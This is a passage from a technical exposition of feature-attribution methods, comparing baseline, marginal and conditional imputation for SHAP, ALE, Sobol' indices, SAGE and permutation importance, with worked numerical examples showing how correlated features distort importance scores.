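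Real models can require many more background rows. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. With 100 background rows, the attribution to the hour of the day is −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign is uncertain. With the full test set, the interval runs from 0.0 to 5.1. Narrowing the interval tenfold like this takes about a hundred times as many rows, yet the KernelSHAP software at the time warned users who supplied more than 100.

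Even a precisely estimated average attribution can mislead, because large positive and negative values cancel. The average for the hour is only about 3 rentals, but the hour has the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single rows. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the baseline attributions before relying on their mean.

The choice of rows matters as much as their number, because the input is compared with those rows. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model rejected a loan application with a score of 0.28, where a higher score means a greater risk of default. Compared with all applications, whose scores average 0.14, the applicant's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each receive an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, whose scores average 0.05, they receive 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively.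 Recently opened accounts are the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 in the first and 0.11 in the second. The applicant presumably wants to know what separates this application from the accepted ones, and a background sample with many other rejected applications partly obscures that.

Drawing each feature uniformly over its range, regardless of the data, can produce a much stranger comparison. Merrick and Taly try this on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The person whose prediction they explain has no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset, but a uniform draw almost never gives zero. Capital gain gets an attribution of −0.79 with uniform draws and −0.03 with rows from the data. When they group the rows by the attributions they produce, one group with 4.4% of the rows gives capital gain an average of −0.70 and accounts for nearly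 all of the −0.03.

### Extrapolation

Like a fixed baseline, marginal imputation creates mixed inputs, even when every background row is real. In the running example, about 95% of real cases with x1 = 2 have an x2 between 0.4 and 2.8. To compute F_1, the analyst combines x1 = 2 with x2 values from the whole dataset, and about two thirds of these fall outside that range. For F_2, where x2 = 1, 37% of the x1 values fall outside the corresponding range. The model therefore has to extrapolate to combinations of values that are rare or absent in its training data.

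Some combinations of real features are impossible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. They point out that SHAP values have the same problem as partial dependence because they involve the same operations. They knew of no earlier systematic study of how badly the problem affects SHAP.

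Hooker had already raised this concern in 2007, warning that common diagnostics can put too much weight on how a function behaves in regions of very low probability. Experiments in *Please Stop Permuting Features* by Hooker and Mentch (2019) show how this happens. Most of them use permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows.

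In Hooker and Mentch's main experiment, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each have a weight of 1, and feature 9 has a weight of 1.2. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and all other pairs are independent. They fit a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a small neural network and a linear regression to 2,000 simulated cases.

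Without correlation, all three models rank the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network rank features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, while the linear regression keeps the correct order. Hooker and Mentch also prove that the partial dependence curve of a linear regression is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient, whatever the correlation. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model whose predictions are inaccurate away from the data. More training data removes the error when the correlation is weak, but at high correlations some of it remains even with 5,000 cases.

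In a smaller experiment that shows the mechanism, Hooker and Mentch train random forests on 200 cases. The outcome is x1 plus noise, so x2 is irrelevant, but x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, which puts the cases close to the diagonal of a square. Near the diagonal, the forests' predictions follow x1. Almost no cases have a high x1 and a low x2, so in that corner each tree averages outcomes from cases further along the diagonal. Some trees use cases with a similar x1 and others use cases with a similar x2. The forests' predictions in the corner therefore depend on x2, and shuffling x2 makes it look important. For neural networks trained on the same data, the problem is mostly that predictions away from the diagonal vary widely from one network to the next.

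This is consistent with the rule that unused features get zero, because the forests do use x2, but only where there are no data. Marginal imputation describes the trained model correctly here, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x2 influences the outcome. The experiments use a strong correlation and deliberately little noise, so they demonstrate the mechanism better than they show how large the error is in practice. Hiabu and colleagues add that two models with identical predictions wherever there are data can get different SHAP values. Marginal explanations can therefore mislead readers about a model's predictions for real cases, because they also depend on how the model behaves where there are no data.

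Marginal methods remain popular nonetheless. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, attribute this to convenience, since the methods work with any model, need only its outputs, and are widely available in software.

One partial remedy is to mark the stretch of each ICE curve that lies within the data. Hooker and Mentch draw that part as a solid line, so the reader can see where the model is extrapolating. They warn against averaging only the solid parts. If x1 and x2 are positively correlated, the solid parts at high values of x1 come mostly from rows with high values of x2, so changes due to x2 would appear in the averaged curve as effects of x1.

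## Conditional decomposition: absent features drawn given the present ones

Averaging only the solid parts of the ICE curves amounts to a third way of filling in absent features. The analyst draws them only from cases that share the values of the present features:

F_S(x) = E[F(X) given X_S = x_S]

The effects that follow from these restricted predictions form the conditional decomposition, or c-fANOVA. Suppose a rent model has to make a prediction for a flat known only to have five rooms. Conditional imputation averages the model's predictions for real five-room flats. Marginal imputation also uses studios, with their number of rooms changed to five.

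In the running example, cases with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.6. The model's output for them is 4 + 3x2, so F_1 = 4 + 3·1.6 = 8.8, compared with 4 under marginal imputation.

If the features are continuous, hardly any case matches x_S exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. This is the main practical difficulty with the method.

### The best guess from partial information

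One argument for the conditional expectation, given in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), is that it minimizes the mean squared error. For someone who knows the present features and how the features are distributed, but not the values of the absent ones, F_S(x) is therefore the best guess of the model's prediction. In the running example, the outputs among cases with x1 = 2 have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Guessing 8.8 therefore gives a root-mean-square error of 1.8, while guessing the marginal value, 4, gives an error of 5.1.

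A conditional main effect is the change in our best guess of the model's output when we learn one feature's value. These guesses average to the model's overall mean, so conditional main effects always average to zero over the data, unlike marginal ones.

If the model is the best possible predictor of the outcome, then F_S is the best possible prediction of the outcome from the features in S. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* that an analyst can then estimate F_S by training a new model on those features alone. Real models fall short of this ideal, so the retrained model's predictions can differ from F_S.

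Conditional imputation uses only combinations of feature values that occur together, so it does not require extrapolation. Two models that make the same predictions wherever there are data therefore have the same conditional effects.

### M-plots

Plotting F_i against x_i gives the conditional counterpart of a partial dependence plot. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls it an M-plot, with M for "marginal", because it describes the joint distribution of the output and x1 after marginalizing over x2. The name is confusing because the M-plot belongs to the conditional decomposition and the partial dependence plot to the marginal one. The R package gbm has added to the confusion by using "marginal plot" for partial dependence.

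A crude way to estimate an M-plot at a given value of x1 is to take the rows with x1 close to that value, set their x1 to exactly that value, and average the model's outputs. Apley illustrates the difference from partial dependence with 200 cases that lie close to the line x2 = x1. At x1 = 0.3, the M-plot uses only values of x2 near 0.3, while partial dependence uses the whole range of x2, so most of the points it averages over are far from any case.

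The M-plot in the running example is the curve 2.8x1 + 0.8x1², while the partial dependence plot is the line 2x1. At x1 = 2, their heights are 8.8 and 4. They differ by 4.8 because x2 tends to be high when x1 is high. Apley compares this to omitted variable bias in regression. For example, if a regression of wages on education leaves out ability, the education coefficient may include part of the effect of ability.

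For this reason Apley considers M-plots of little use for showing main effects, and proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots instead. These also use only cases near each value of x1, but they average the slope of the output with respect to x1 and add up the averages. In the running example the slope is 2 + x2, which averages 2 + 0.8x1 among cases with a given x1, so the ALE curve is 2x1 + 0.4x1² plus a constant. The standalone x2 term contributes nothing, because its slope with respect to x1 is zero.

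Whether the M-plot is biased depends on what it is used for. It overstates how much the output would change if x1 changed and x2 stayed the same, but it correctly shows what output to expect when only x1 is known.

### The original definition of SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values as the Shapley values of the model's conditional expectations. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's expected output when we learn that feature, averaged over all orders in which we could learn the features. The values sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output.

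Conditional expectations are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximate them using two optional assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the marginal expectation equals the model's output with absent features set to their means, which gives the baseline decomposition with b at the feature means.

The approximation became standard in practice. In *shapr* (2025), Jullum, Olsen and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee's estimation method computes marginal Shapley values, and that almost all the software packages they review compute only those. One exception is a version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, which is meant to estimate conditional values by following the paths in the trees, but they warn that its estimates are often severely biased. Their own package, shapr, concentrates on conditional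 values. They credit *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), which Jullum co-wrote, as the first paper to identify the mismatch and offer a way to compute the values as defined.

Theoretical work still uses the conditional definition. For example, *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) uses it to extend SHAP to models with several outputs. Readers of a SHAP plot therefore need to know which imputation the software used, because the name "SHAP" does not specify it. Some papers call the conditional version "observational" and the marginal version "interventional".

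### Effects for two normal features

The conditional effects have simple formulas when the features follow a joint normal distribution. The average of feature 2 among cases with a given x1 is then

E[X2 given X1 = x1] = μ2 + (x1 − μ1)σ12/Var(X1)

where μ1 and μ2 are the means and σ12 is the covariance. Take a linear model first, F(x) = β1x1 + β2x2. As *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) observes, the average output of a linear model is its output at the average input, so this conditional mean is all we need. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the effects:

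f_∅ = β1μ1 + β2μ2

f_1(x) = β1(x1 − μ1) + (x1 − μ1)β2σ12/Var(X1)

f_2(x) = β2(x2 − μ2) + (x2 − μ2)β1σ12/Var(X2)

f_12(x) = −(x1 − μ1)β2σ12/Var(X1) − (x2 − μ2)β1σ12/Var(X2)

The first term of each main effect is the same as in the marginal decomposition. The second is a cross-correlation term, which in f_1 is the part of feature 2's contribution that we can predict from x1.

The main effects count some contributions twice. All of feature 2's contribution is in f_2, and the part that can be predicted from feature 1 is also in f_1. The same is true of feature 1's contribution, with the roles reversed. The interaction effect subtracts both duplicates, so it is generally nonzero even though the model has no interaction. For F = 2x1 + x2 at (2, 1), with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, the main effects are 5.6 and 2.6 and the interaction effect is −3.2, for a total of 5.

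For standardized features with correlation ρ, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the Shapley values in closed form:

φ_1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

φ_2 = β2x2 + (ρ/2)(β1x2 − β2x1)

The second terms, which Rozenfeld finds difficult to interpret, come from splitting the interaction evenly. Each feature gains half of what it predicts about the other feature's contribution and loses half of what the other feature predicts about its own contribution. At (2, 1) in the linear example, both halves happen to be 0.8, so they cancel and the Shapley values are 4 and 1, as they would be without correlation. At (2, 2), the values are 3.2 and 2.8 instead of 4 and 2.

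Adding an interaction term β12x1x2 to the model adds the following to the main effect of feature 1, with the matching expression for feature 2:

β12(x1 − μ1)(μ2 + σ12x1/Var(X1)) − β12σ12

It adds this to the interaction effect:

β12(x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2) + β12σ12 − β12σ12[(x1 − μ1)x1/Var(X1) + (x2 − μ2)x2/Var(X2)]

The first two terms of the second expression are the marginal interaction. The rest removes the parts of the product that are already in the main effects. For the running example, the formulas reduce to

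f_1(x) = 2.8x1 + 0.8x1² − 0.8

f_2(x) = 2.6x2 + 0.8x2² − 0.8

f_12(x) = x1x2 + 0.8 − 0.8x1 − 1.6x2 − 0.8x1² − 0.8x2²

At (2, 1), the restricted predictions are F_∅ = 0.8, F_1 = 8.8, F_2 = 3.4 and F = 7, and the effects are 0.8, 8.0, 2.6 and −4.4. Since averaging is linear, we can also decompose each term of the model separately and add the results:

| Term of the model | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | Value of the term |
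|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 4 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | −1.6 | 1 |
| x1x2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | −1.2 | 2 |
| Whole model | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | −4.4 | 7 |

The term 2x1 contributes 1.6 to the main effect of feature 2, and the term x2 contributes 1.6 to the main effect of feature 1. Even the product x1x2, which raises the prediction by 2, makes the interaction effect more negative, because the interaction effect corrects for what we expect the product to be when we know only one feature. We expect 3.2 if we know only that x1 = 2, and 0.8 if we know only that x2 = 1.

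The Shapley values are 8.0 − 2.2 = 5.8 for feature 1 and 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4 for feature 2, compared with 4.6 and 1.6 under marginal imputation. Feature 2 gets so little because its contributions in the two possible orders partly cancel. If we learn x2 = 1 first, our best guess of the model's output rises from 0.8 to 3.4, a change of +2.6. If we already know that x1 = 2, we expect x2 to be 1.6, so learning that it is only 1 lowers the guess from 8.8 to 7, a change of −1.8. The average of the two changes is 0.4.

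### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Cross-correlation terms can give credit to a feature that does not appear in the model. Take F(x) = 2x1 at x = (1, 1), where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Feature 1 alone determines the output, so its main effect is 2. Cases with x2 = 1 have an average x1 of 0.9, so knowing feature 2 alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8, which is its main effect. The interaction effect is 2 − 2 − 1.8 = −1.8, and the Shapley values are 1.1 for feature 1 and 0.9 for feature 2.

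These values measure how knowing the features changes the output we expect, and knowing x2 does change it as long as we don't know x1. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), following Jethani and colleagues, draws the same distinction between a model's dependence on the information a feature carries and its "algebraic dependence" on the feature.

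The credit can also be negative. If x = (0, 1), feature 1 is at its mean and the output is at its average of 0, but the Shapley values are −0.9 for feature 1 and 0.9 for feature 2. Given only x2 = 1, the expected output is 1.8, and adding x1 = 0 brings it back to 0.

This is consistent with the rule that a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Rozenfeld explains in a footnote that the rule applies to the restricted predictions, not to the model. Feature 2 adds 1.8 to the restricted prediction when no other feature is present, so it contributes to a group.

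However, the effects that involve an unused feature always sum to zero. Their sum is the difference between the prediction and the restricted prediction with only that feature absent, and these are equal when the model does not use the feature. In the example, feature 2's main effect of 1.8 and its interaction of −1.8 cancel. Its Shapley value is positive only because it includes the whole main effect but only half of the interaction.

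Fumagalli and colleagues find the same pattern with four normally distributed features, one of which is noise that the outcome does not depend on. They fit a linear model with the correct interaction terms and explain its prediction for a case in which every feature equals 1. When every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, the main effect of the noise feature is about as large as those of the other three. For the true function, 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the exact main effects are 6.5 for each feature in the formula and 6.4 for the noise feature. Yet the noise feature adds nothing once we know the other three, and each of those three adds little once we know the rest.

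*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) includes a linear model in which an unused feature gets as high a conditional Shapley value as one of the features the model uses. The paper notes that dividing credit between correlated features can seem natural when the model uses both, but less so when it uses only one. Researchers disagree about whether giving credit to an unused feature is a fault.

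### Identical features

As the correlation approaches 1, the Shapley values of 1.1 and 0.9 both approach 1. In that limit the two features always have the same value, so knowing either one gives the same information.

At x1 = x2 = 1, conditional imputation would give each feature a value of 1 for all four of the models 2x1, 2x2, x1 + x2 and 100x1 − 98x2, because they make the same predictions whenever x1 = x2. Marginal imputation would give (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (100, −98). The marginal values distinguish between the formulas, but only by evaluating the models at inputs where the two features differ, and the data contain no such inputs. The conditional values don't show which column a model uses, and this matters if someone later changes or removes a column.

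If k features are always identical, each gets a credit of 2/k. Adding a duplicate column to a dataset can therefore make an important feature look less important, even if the model ignores the new column.

The interaction effects of identical features alternate in sign. With three copies, any nonempty group gives a restricted prediction of 2. The three main effects are therefore 2 each, the three pairwise interactions are −2 each, and the three-way interaction is +2. These effects don't depend on how the model combines the copies.

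### Interaction in the model and redundancy in the data

A conditional interaction effect thus combines interaction in the model, where the influence of one feature depends on the value of another, with redundancy in the data, where two features carry some of the same information.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, study the conditional decomposition in terms of generalized additive models (GAMs), which are sums of functions that each depend on one or a few features. They call this decomposition the observational Shapley-GAM.

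If a model is a simple GAM, meaning a sum of functions of single features, marginal Shapley values recover those functions up to constants, however strongly the features depend on each other. In a test with KernelSHAP and a GAM trained on real data, the attributions for one feature fell almost exactly on that feature's curve in the model. Conditional Shapley values are guaranteed to recover the functions only if the features are independent.

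Bordt and von Luxburg show that this requirement is necessary with the model x1 + x2 and two standard normal features with correlation ρ. The conditional effects are

f_1(x) = (1 + ρ)x1

f_2(x) = (1 + ρ)x2

f_12(x) = −ρ(x1 + x2)

The conditional decomposition contains an interaction effect even though the model is additive. The Shapley value of feature 1 is (1 + ρ/2)x1 − (ρ/2)x2, so it also depends on x2. With ρ = 0.8, this value is mostly between 0.6 and 1.55 for cases with x1 = 1. Analysts often plot a feature's Shapley values against the feature itself and take vertical scatter as a sign of interactions in the model. Here the scatter comes entirely from the correlation.

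The same problem would affect Bordt and von Luxburg's proposed summary measure, which is the average number of features per effect, weighted by effect size. They compute it with marginal imputation, which gives exactly 1 for x1 + x2. With conditional imputation and a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 1.3.

The sign of a conditional interaction does not distinguish the two sources either. In the running example, the model's product term raises the prediction by 2 and the marginal interaction is +2.8, but the conditional interaction is −4.4. Redundancy can produce an interaction of either sign, because it offsets the main effects, which can be positive or negative. For x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.8, f_12 is −1.6 at (1, 1) and +1.6 at (−1, −1). If the correlation is −0.8, the interaction at (1, 1) is +1.6, because a high value of either feature makes a low value of the other likely. The main effects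 are then only 0.2 each, and the interaction makes up most of the output of 2.

Averaging over the whole dataset does not solve the problem. König and colleagues study how much of an outcome's variance each set of features can explain, using conditional expectations and the best possible predictor. In their first case, the outcome is x1 + x2 and the features are independent. In their second, it is x1 + x2 + √6·x1x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance, and the two together explain all of it. The second case has a strong interaction and considerable redundancy, but the interaction adds exactly as much joint explanatory power as the redundancy removes.

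König and colleagues use a model of house prices as their example with real data. Longitude and latitude have limited value separately, but predict well in combination with the other features because together they give the exact location. Proximity to the ocean predicts well by itself, but adds little to features that already give the location. An analyst would want to know about both relationships, but one raises the combined figure and the other lowers it. To separate them, they first split the predictor into main effects and a "pure" interaction, building on Hooker's decomposition for dependent features.

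## From effects to attributions and importance scores

The imputation determines the effects, but an interaction effect does not belong to any one feature. Every method that gives each feature a single score therefore also needs a rule for how much of each interaction effect to count in that score. Two methods with the same imputation can give different scores solely because they count interactions differently.

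### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three options:

pure effect of feature i = F_i(x) − F_∅ = f_i(x)

partial effect of feature i = Σ f_S(x) / |S|, summed over all subsets S that contain i

full effect of feature i = F(x) − F_−i(x) = Σ f_S(x), summed over all subsets S that contain i

Here F_−i is the restricted prediction with only feature i absent. The pure effect is the change in the output when feature i becomes present before any other feature, and the full effect is the change when it becomes present last. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which averages the change over all orders in which the features can become present.

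Their example is F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, with three independent standard normal features. Each term is then one effect under marginal imputation, conditional imputation and a baseline at the means. At x = (1, 2, 3) the terms are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 6, which sum to F = 14.

| Feature | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 2/2 + 6/3 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 2/2 + 6/3 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 |
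| 3 | 3 | 3 + 6/3 = 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Sum | 6 | 14 | 28 |

Only the partial effects add up to the prediction. The pure effects leave out 8 units of interaction, while the full effects count the two-way interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times. The top-ranked feature also changes, from feature 3 by pure effect to feature 2 by full effect.

A pure or full effect needs only two restricted predictions, whereas an exact Shapley value needs all 2^d. The Banzhaf value, which Gevaert and Saeys include in their classification of methods, is another way to share the interactions. It halves a feature's share for each additional feature in the interaction, so feature 1 would get 1 + 2/2 + 6/4 = 3.5.

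The same options exist for pairs of features. The pure interaction of features 1 and 2 is 2. The full interaction adds the three-way effect, for a total of 8, and a common partial version adds half of it, for a total of 5.

A feature's full effect can be smaller than its pure effect. In the running example with a correlation of 0.8, the pure, partial and full effects of feature 1 are 3.2, 4.6 and 6 under marginal imputation, but 8.0, 5.8 and 3.6 under conditional imputation. The conditional interaction is negative because it removes what the main effects count twice. A gap between pure and full effects therefore indicates interaction in the model only under baseline or marginal imputation. The additive model x1 + x2 has no interaction, but at (1, 1) with the same correlation, feature 1 has a conditional pure effect of 1.8 and a full effect of 0.2.

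### Where the common methods fall

Most methods for explaining a single prediction fit into a grid of the two choices. This one follows the classification by Fumagalli and colleagues:

| Imputation | Pure (no interactions) | Partial (a share of them) | Full (all of them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ArchAttribute | Baseline SHAP, integrated gradients | Occlusion, individual conditional expectation (ICE) |
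| Marginal | Partial dependence | Interventional SHAP | None listed |
| Conditional | M-plot | Observational SHAP | PredDiff |

The three versions of SHAP differ only in their imputation. Baseline SHAP and occlusion use the same imputation but differ in how much of the interactions they count.

Occlusion covers part of an image with a constant colour and records how far the prediction falls. In the example above, setting feature 1 to its baseline of zero gives F(0, 2, 3) = 5, a fall of 9. PredDiff also measures the change in the prediction, but it replaces the patch with draws from the conditional distribution given the rest of the image. If the surroundings largely determine the missing patch, the prediction hardly changes and the patch gets a low score. ArchAttribute instead inserts one feature into the baseline input, so feature 1 gets F(1, 0, 0) − F(0, 0, 0) = 1.

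Partial dependence plots and M-plots show pure effects once the analyst subtracts the model's average output. On an ICE curve, the difference between the row's actual prediction and another point is a full effect if that row is the case we want to explain, because all the other features keep their observed values. It is a pure effect if the row only supplies the baseline for another case.

No local method in the survey combines marginal imputation with full effects, although the calculation is easy. The analyst would replace one feature of the case with values from the background sample, keep the other features fixed and average the change in the output.

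### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley proposed to avoid the problems of both partial dependence plots and M-plots, fit the grid only partly. To draw an ALE curve for feature 1, the analyst:

1. Divides the range of feature 1 into short intervals and sorts the rows into them.
2. Runs the model twice on each row, with feature 1 at the upper and then the lower edge of its interval, and takes the difference.
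3. Averages the differences within each interval.
4. Adds up the averages from left to right and shifts the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

This takes two model calls per row, however many intervals there are, and it works for decision trees because it needs no derivatives.

ALE averages changes in the output, whereas every method in the grid compares averages of the output or, like integrated gradients, divides up a difference between two outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues describe ALE as a pure conditional effect on the model's slope. They add that its relation to the model's effects is hard to state precisely, because it depends on an unknown conditional distribution.

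In the running example, the centred ALE curve for feature 1 is 2x1 + 0.4x1² − 0.4. At x1 = 2 it equals 5.2, while the pure effect is 3.2 under marginal imputation and 8.0 under conditional imputation. If the model does not use a feature, its ALE and partial dependence curves are both flat, because changing the feature never changes the output. The height of the ALE curve at x1 = 2 also depends on the cases at every lower value of x1, while F_1 there depends only on cases with x1 = 2.

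ALE also has interaction effects, which combine with its constant and main effects to form a separate decomposition of the model. At (2, 1), the constant is 0.8, the main effects are 5.2 and 1.0, and the interaction, x1x2 − 0.4x1² − 0.4x2², is 0 at this point. The sum is again 7. Apley proves that applying ALE to one of these interaction effects gives main effects of zero, so by ALE's measure the interaction contains no main effects.

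### A word that changes sign

Fumagalli and colleagues show how much the second choice can matter for a single prediction. They use a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to score film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They explain its score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", using a baseline imputation that replaces absent words with mask tokens.

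The model scores the whole sentence 0.812 and the fully masked sentence 0.536. The attributions therefore account for only the difference, 0.276, and most of the positive score is already in the baseline.

The pure effect of "enjoyable" is positive, while those of "bad", "but" and "acting" are negative. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that the result for "acting" may reflect a bias in the model. The partial effect of "enjoyable" is larger than its pure effect, and those of "bad" and "acting" are less negative. The partial effect of "but" is positive because "but" has strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". The full effects are mostly positive.

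The signs differ because they describe the effect of "but" in different contexts. When every other word is masked, "but" lowers the model's score. In the whole sentence, it helps turn a complaint into a recommendation, which is closer to how a reader would describe its role. Saying that "but" lowered the score would be correct as a pure effect and misleading as an account of the sentence. However, this is one sentence and one model, and the pure effect depends on how the model handles an input made almost entirely of masks.

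### Scores based on variance

To score features for a whole dataset, we can replace F_S(x) with a number v(S) that describes the restricted prediction over all cases. The same definitions then apply. The pure score of feature i is v(i) − v(∅), the full score is v(all features) − v(all except i), and the partial score is the Shapley value of v.

One option is the variance of the restricted prediction:

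v(S) = variance of F_S(X)

If the features are independent, the pure score divided by the model's variance is the first-order Sobol' index, which counts only the feature's main effect. The full score divided by the same variance is the total Sobol' index, which also counts every interaction involving the feature. In the independent version of the running example, where the effects have variances of 4, 1 and 1, feature 1 gets a pure score of 4, a partial score of 4.5 and a full score of 5.

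The partial score is called the Shapley effect. When the features are independent, it lies between the two unnormalized Sobol' indices. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for using it with dependent features too. They define v(S) with the conditional expectation, so v(S) is the output variance explained by the features in S. Knowing one more feature can never reduce this amount, so no Shapley effect is negative. Rescaling a feature, or applying any other invertible transformation to it, leaves its score unchanged.

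Sobol' indices are harder to interpret under dependence. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that they lose their meaning as a division into individual and interaction effects. To see why, let m(S) be what remains of v(S) after subtracting the terms of all smaller subsets. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that

m(S) = variance of f_S(X) + Σ cov(f_L(X), f_L′(X))

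where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different subsets L and L′ that together make up S. With independent features every covariance is zero. With two dependent features the interaction term is

m(12) = Var(f_12) + 2cov(f_1, f_2) + 2cov(f_1, f_12) + 2cov(f_2, f_12)

For the earlier model F = 2x1, with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional effects are f_1 = 2x1, f_2 = 1.8x2 and f_12 = −1.8x2. Their variances are 4, 3.24 and 3.24. The covariance is 3.24 between f_1 and f_2, and −3.24 between f_12 and each of the other two. The interaction term is therefore 3.24 + 2(3.24 − 3.24 − 3.24) = −3.24, although a variance cannot be negative and the model has no interaction.

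Splitting this term equally gives the Shapley effects. Feature 1 gets 4 − 1.62 = 2.38, and feature 2, which the model never uses, gets 3.24 − 1.62 = 1.62, or about 40% of the total variance of 4. The pure scores are 4 and 3.24, and the full scores are 0.76 and 0. Each pure score is larger than the corresponding full score, which reverses the usual order of the two Sobol' indices, because each feature explains much more variance alone than it adds to what the other explains.

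Owen and Prieur consider such sharing reasonable, at least in the extreme case where each of two features determines the other exactly. The output is then a function of either feature alone, so the two get equal Shapley effects, even when the formula gives one a weight a million times larger.

### Scores based on loss

Variance describes how much the predictions move, whether or not they are correct. To measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, the analyst also needs the true outcomes Y and a loss, such as the squared error:

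v(S) = −average loss of F_S(X) as a prediction of Y

The full score is permutation importance under marginal imputation and conditional importance under conditional imputation. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced the partial score as Shapley additive global importance (SAGE). They argue that full scores undervalue redundant features, since removing one of two identical features doesn't change predictive performance, and that pure scores undervalue features that work only in combination.

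SAGE is defined using the conditional distribution but is usually computed using the marginal one. Covert and colleagues define the restricted prediction as a conditional expectation, partly because this keeps it as close as possible to the full model. But their algorithm draws the absent features from their marginal distribution. They call this an approximation and hope that later work will make it unnecessary. They acknowledge that the approximation shifts the scores away from the information in each feature and towards the mechanism of the model.

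The difference is easy to see for F = 2x1 with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the outcome equals the model's output and the loss is the squared error:

| Score | Imputation | Interactions counted | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE as defined | Conditional | Partial | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| SAGE as usually computed | Marginal | Partial | 4 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Full | 4 | 0 |
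| Conditional importance | Conditional | Full | 0.76 | 0 |

SAGE values, as defined, match the Shapley effects under squared error whenever the model is the best possible predictor, because the reduction in loss then equals the variance explained. Conditional importance also gives the unused feature zero, since a full score never credits a feature that the model does not use.

The two importance scores in the table use the formula from Fumagalli and colleagues, which averages the predictions and then computes the loss. Standard permutation importance computes the loss for each shuffled row and then averages the losses. Under squared error, the second method adds the variance of the predictions across draws, which in the example doubles the score of feature 1 from 4 to 8 and leaves feature 2 at zero.

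The SAGE algorithm repeatedly draws a random case and a random feature order, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the loss falls at each step. It stops when the uncertainty is small compared with the spread of the scores. Covert and colleagues report that this needs between 100 and 10,000 times fewer model calls than computing Shapley values of the loss for every case and averaging them. The familiar SHAP bar chart instead averages the absolute SHAP values of each feature. It does not use the outcomes, so it cannot show whether a feature makes the predictions better or worse.

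Covert and colleagues also test whether the scores of several features add up to their joint predictive power. For each of five datasets, they draw several thousand subsets of features, retrain a model on each subset and correlate its performance with the subset's total score. SAGE has the highest or close to the highest correlation on every dataset, but its lead over permutation importance is small. SAGE reaches 0.994 on bank marketing data and 0.487 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared with 0.992 and 0.486 for permutation importance. Scores from retraining without one feature at a time do much worse on MNIST, with a correlation of −0.45, because a retrained model loses little accuracy without any single pixel. The test favours SAGE somewhat, since Shapley values are by construction the additive scores that best fit the values of all subsets, under a particular weighting.

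In another experiment they corrupt the bank data, for example by shifting the month by one. The corrupted feature's SAGE value falls well below its value on clean data, which helps identify the source of the model's lower accuracy.

### Misleading scores under correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, dispute that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features. They compare Shapley values with the leave-one-covariate-out score (LOCO), the increase in squared error when the best predictor cannot use a feature. For the best possible model, LOCO equals the full score under conditional imputation.

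Their main example is a linear outcome in which feature 1 has one weight and all other features share another. Here are the scores of feature 1 for ten features with variance 1 and weights of 0 or 1:

| Weight of feature 1 | Weight of each other feature | Relation between features | LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Independent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
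| 0 | 1 | Identical | 0 | 8.1 |

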